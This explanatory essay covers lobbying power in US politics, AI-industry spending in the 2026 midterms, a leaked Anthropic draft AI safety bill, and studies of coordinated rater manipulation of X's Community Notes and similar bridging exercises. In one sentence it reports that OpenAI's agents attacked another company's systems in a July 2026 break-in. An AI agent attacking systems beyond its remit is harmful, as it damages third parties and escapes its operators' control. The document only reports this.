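In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whose preferences shape US policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, their proxy for economic elites. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

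The table gives the estimated rise in the probability of adoption as support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens have almost no influence once the model accounts for economic elites and interest groups, although they look influential when considered alone. Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

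The inference is weaker than the headlines suggested. People with middle and high incomes mostly want the same things (the correlation was 0.78), so it is hard to tell statistically whose support mattered. Omar Bashir ran the same test on simulated data in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) and found that it tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found only 185 questions on which the middle and the rich took opposite sides, and the rich got their way on 53% of them. Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because richer people agree with them don't have much influence. That is a fair point, but it is a more modest claim than the original inference.

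The result for interest groups is more reliable, because the groups' positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted. Its weakness is different. Groups choose which issues to take sides on, and a group that does so mainly when it expects to win will look more powerful than it is.

### AI money in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, which Fortune (2026) calculates is one for every two members of Congress. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

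For the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million in lobbying spending, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different definitions of lobbying, since Nvidia used one from tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying statute.

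Companies and their executives spent far more on the 2026 elections, through two rival networks. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the donor figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
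| Large donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its Public First Action arm |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million opposing him. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, while Fortune (2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, had no large AI donor and told both sides on election night that he wouldn't let them guide his decisions.

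Other investments went badly. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks had largely stopped backing candidates directly in general elections by election day. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the campaign.

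Olson's small groups did organise first and spend heavily, but lost much of their advantage once voters were paying attention. Money is probably more useful on details that voters never hear about, and for stopping a law rather than passing one. As a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Hurdles like this protect well-funded companies from hostile bills, just as they protect intense minorities.

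### The bill that Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge.

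Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators inspect developers, who could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to know what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. Political scientists call this kind of help a legislative subsidy. A lobbyist does work that a sympathetic legislator has no staff to do, and the legislator starts from a text in which the lobbyist has already made the small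 decisions.

Critics examined those decisions within days. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. But he considered the bill's provisions on emergency shutdowns and the power to issue detailed rules weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes both and accuses the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also points out that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, would have fallen far below the damage threshold.

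David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, criticized the draft from the other direction, saying it covered too many companies and would hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Two days after the leak, Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the company would reconsider the thresholds, which it had copied from California law, and look for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

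It is difficult to tell from the text whether this was attempted capture. A company that wanted to escape regulation would want a high threshold and a judicial check. But as Bullock noted, so might someone who wanted safety rules and distrusted the people who would enforce them. The administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic was also paying for half of Public First Action's campaign for stricter regulation.

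The episode is clearer evidence of the access one developer had to the people who write federal law. The developer could show them a complete bill without the knowledge of its models' users or the states whose rules the bill would override. The criticism worked quickly, but only because somebody gave the draft to a reporter.

### How many raters it takes to hide a note

Much of the evidence on manipulation of bridging comes from Community Notes. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the system and see what would have changed the result.

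In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested X's published algorithm on simulated data, because real data can't show which notes deserved to appear or which raters were honest. They created 20,000 notes with known helpfulness and 10,750 raters with known biases, and generated about 1.8 million ratings distributed as on X. They then made some raters mark down every helpful note that leaned towards one side.

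When about 20% of raters did this, the system published none of the helpful notes from the targeted side and treated the other side's notes as before. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, and the share was lowest when raters were polarised and chose which notes to rate according to side. X's algorithm discards raters who often disagree with its final verdicts, but this stops working once there are enough dishonest raters to change the verdicts.

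X had about 1.15 million raters in the data that Truong and colleagues used, so five per cent would be almost 58,000 people. A secret campaign of that size seems unlikely, but that many people could plausibly rate along partisan lines without anyone organising them. Even with no dishonest raters, the simulated system failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes.

Ordinary disagreement can have the same effect as an attack. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative challenger had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote corrections, but none got enough agreement to appear.

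*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, people whose past ratings resembled its writer's gave it more support, and people with opposed ratings voted it down. Notes on posts about politics or health, or by influential accounts, were more likely to disappear. This doesn't prove coordination, because thousands of people who dislike a note can vote it down without talking to each other.

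### The ten busiest raters

A few people can also have a large effect just by rating a lot. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between 2021 and 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings. In a sample of notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, the most active raters were also the most partisan.

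Nudo and colleagues then deleted the ten most active of the 1.3 million raters and ran the algorithm again. Of the 152,565 notes on display, 4,587 (3%) lost that status.

The ten may have done nothing wrong, since conscientious volunteers could also have given good notes the last bit of support they needed. The researchers didn't test the effect of deleting the same number of ratings at random, so some of the change may come from losing that much data rather than from who supplied it. They also let the algorithm rescore old notes, which X normally locks after two weeks. To limit the influence of very active raters, X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1%, and a note that then does badly has to collect more ratings before it can appear.

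Rating notes on X fits Olson's account of collective action. It takes time and benefits everyone who reads the notes, so most people leave it to others. The people who do rate them are the ones who care most, and they tend to be partisans.

### Faking agreement between opponents

Getting a bad note published is harder than hiding a note, because it requires support from both sides rather than just opposition. Selvam and colleagues asked how often a small coordinated group could fake that support. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes for xAI, the company behind X.

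The researchers calculated how many extra ratings each recent note in X's January 2025 data would need to reach the score for display. Of the notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten. That figure assumes the group's accounts could pass for raters anywhere on X's range of viewpoints. With the narrower range they achieved in simulation, it was 7.0%. No note that the system already scored as unhelpful could reach the display score with fewer than ten extra ratings.

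These numbers apply to the core algorithm without X's other protections, such as its checks for accounts that often rate the same notes together. A bad note that reached the public would also attract new raters, whose ratings might take it down.

X has since added a defence that Selvam and colleagues designed. The system calculates a second score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds a note back if the two scores are too far apart. Members of a coordinated group can't control whom X asks, so they can't influence the second score just by choosing to rate a note. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts. This estimate comes from a model of what an attack would require rather than observations of real attacks, and X's employees have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable. But the reasoning is sound,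 and anyone can inspect the code.

A real network was much cruder. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates, including Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The five voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts and often wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

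An unusually large share of the targeted notes disappeared, but the accounts' objections were sometimes right. It is also hard to say how many of the notes would have disappeared anyway, because notes on political posts by prominent people are among the least stable. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts. The case is good evidence that people will try to manipulate a bridging system when an election is at stake, but weaker evidence of how much five accounts can achieve.

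### An exercise with a recruited panel

Community Notes runs continuously, lets people choose what to rate and affects posts that millions of people see. Anthropic's 2023 exercise ran once, with a recruited panel, so a political group couldn't send its members to join. Nobody could dominate by voting heavily either, since participants averaged only a few dozen votes each, whereas the busiest Community Notes raters have cast thousands. X's new defence makes Community Notes slightly more like a recruited panel.

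The panel's quality depends on how participants are recruited. The organisers rely on the survey company to check that every participant is a different real person, which has become harder now that AI agents can fill in questionnaires.

Exercises that anyone can join through a public link are easier to flood. The median Polis exercise in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants, and 5% of that is 17 people. Many campaign groups could recruit more than that in an afternoon. Truong's percentages come from a different algorithm and don't apply directly to Polis. But Polis also infers people's positions from their votes, so a few coordinated participants could block statements if their votes led Polis to place them in a separate opinion group.

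There has been little reason so far to manipulate an AI exercise, because developers can ignore the results, but a binding exercise would be worth manipulating. Members of the citizens' council that Frazier proposes, for example, would be much easier to lobby than an anonymous panel, because companies could identify them and would have three months of training in which to reach them. The members would need the same protections as jurors, such as limits on outside contact, and someone other than the companies would have to choose the experts who taught them.

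### The sponsor's advantages

A developer that sponsors an exercise can influence it without fake accounts. It pays for the process, employs some of the organisers and knows more about the model than any participant, which gives it the kind of influence that lobbyists seek in a legislature.

Suppose a company plans to let its chatbot recommend products for a fee and wants to avoid a rule against it. It could ask participants only about safety and politeness. If someone submits "The AI should never recommend a product because a company paid for it", moderators could reject the statement as a business matter outside the exercise's scope. If the statement is accepted, and 88% of one opinion group and 80% of the other agree with it, its GAC is 0.70. That would pass a cut-off of 0.69 but not one of 0.723, so organisers who see the scores before choosing the cut-off can decide the result.

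Each of these choices could also be innocent, since every exercise needs a scope, some moderation and a cut-off. There is no sign that anyone picked the cut-off in Anthropic's exercise to exclude a particular statement, but an outsider usually couldn't tell if someone had. The sponsor can also drop an unwelcome principle after the exercise ends.

Organisers can easily remove much of this discretion. They can publish the cut-off and the moderation rules before the first vote, let an outside body write the questions, and release the rejected statements afterwards so that people can see whether moderators excluded a whole subject. These steps would not stop a company from declining to hold an exercise on advertising. Companies have less control over a legislature's agenda, because they can lobby against a bill on paid recommendations but can't prevent an opposition member from introducing one.

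### Finding the damage and undoing it

| | Legislature | Bridging exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | Lobbying reports, campaign donations, recorded votes | Votes and code, if the organisers publish them |
| What they often can't see | Private drafts, donors behind front groups | Who controls an account, which questions nobody asked |
| Who can impose a penalty | Voters, and courts if someone broke the law | Usually only the sponsor or the platform |
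| How to undo a bad result | Amend or repeal the law | Run the exercise again, or discard the result |

American disclosure laws made most of the sums above public, but they have large gaps. A nonprofit arm of Leading the Future can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026) describes how the Center for Democratic Priorities bought $5 million of television advertising in a Michigan primary seven months after its creation, with no public record of who was behind it. Lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed but not the clauses it suggested.

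Voters can punish legislators who seem too close to an industry, and fear of this probably did more to limit AI companies in 2026 than any disclosure rule. Repealing a law that an interest group has won is slower, because repeal has to clear the same hurdles as any other bill. The group can therefore keep its gains with far less support than it needed to make them.

Researchers can use a bridging system's open data to test how much a small group affects the results. Nudo and colleagues could remove ten people from the data and recalculate every verdict. Lobbying reports don't allow the same test of Congress, because nobody can rerun a vote without the lobbyists. Such tests are possible only if the platform publishes its data. Truong and colleagues chose to study X because Meta and TikTok, which run similar programmes, don't give researchers access to their data or algorithms. However, published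 data also helps people who want to manipulate the system.

Data also can't reveal motives. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side, but they found that the algorithm's estimates of a note's side can be inaccurate. A fall could also occur because that side started writing worse notes.

The natural way to audit a one-off exercise is to repeat it with a new panel and a different organiser, which would be much easier than repealing a law. But the results from two honest panels would also differ by chance. In the 2023 exercise, the average statement received at most about 140 votes, or 70 from each opinion group if the groups were equal in size. If 85% of each group truly agreed with a statement, its GAC would usually fall between about 0.62 and 0.82, which could put it on either side of the 0.723 cut-off. Narrowing that range to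 0.03 either way would take about eleven times as many votes.

An auditor should therefore ignore individual statements that pass in one exercise and fail in the other, and look for a subject on which the two exercises consistently differ. If most statements about advertising did well with the second organiser and badly with the first, the first organiser would need to explain why.
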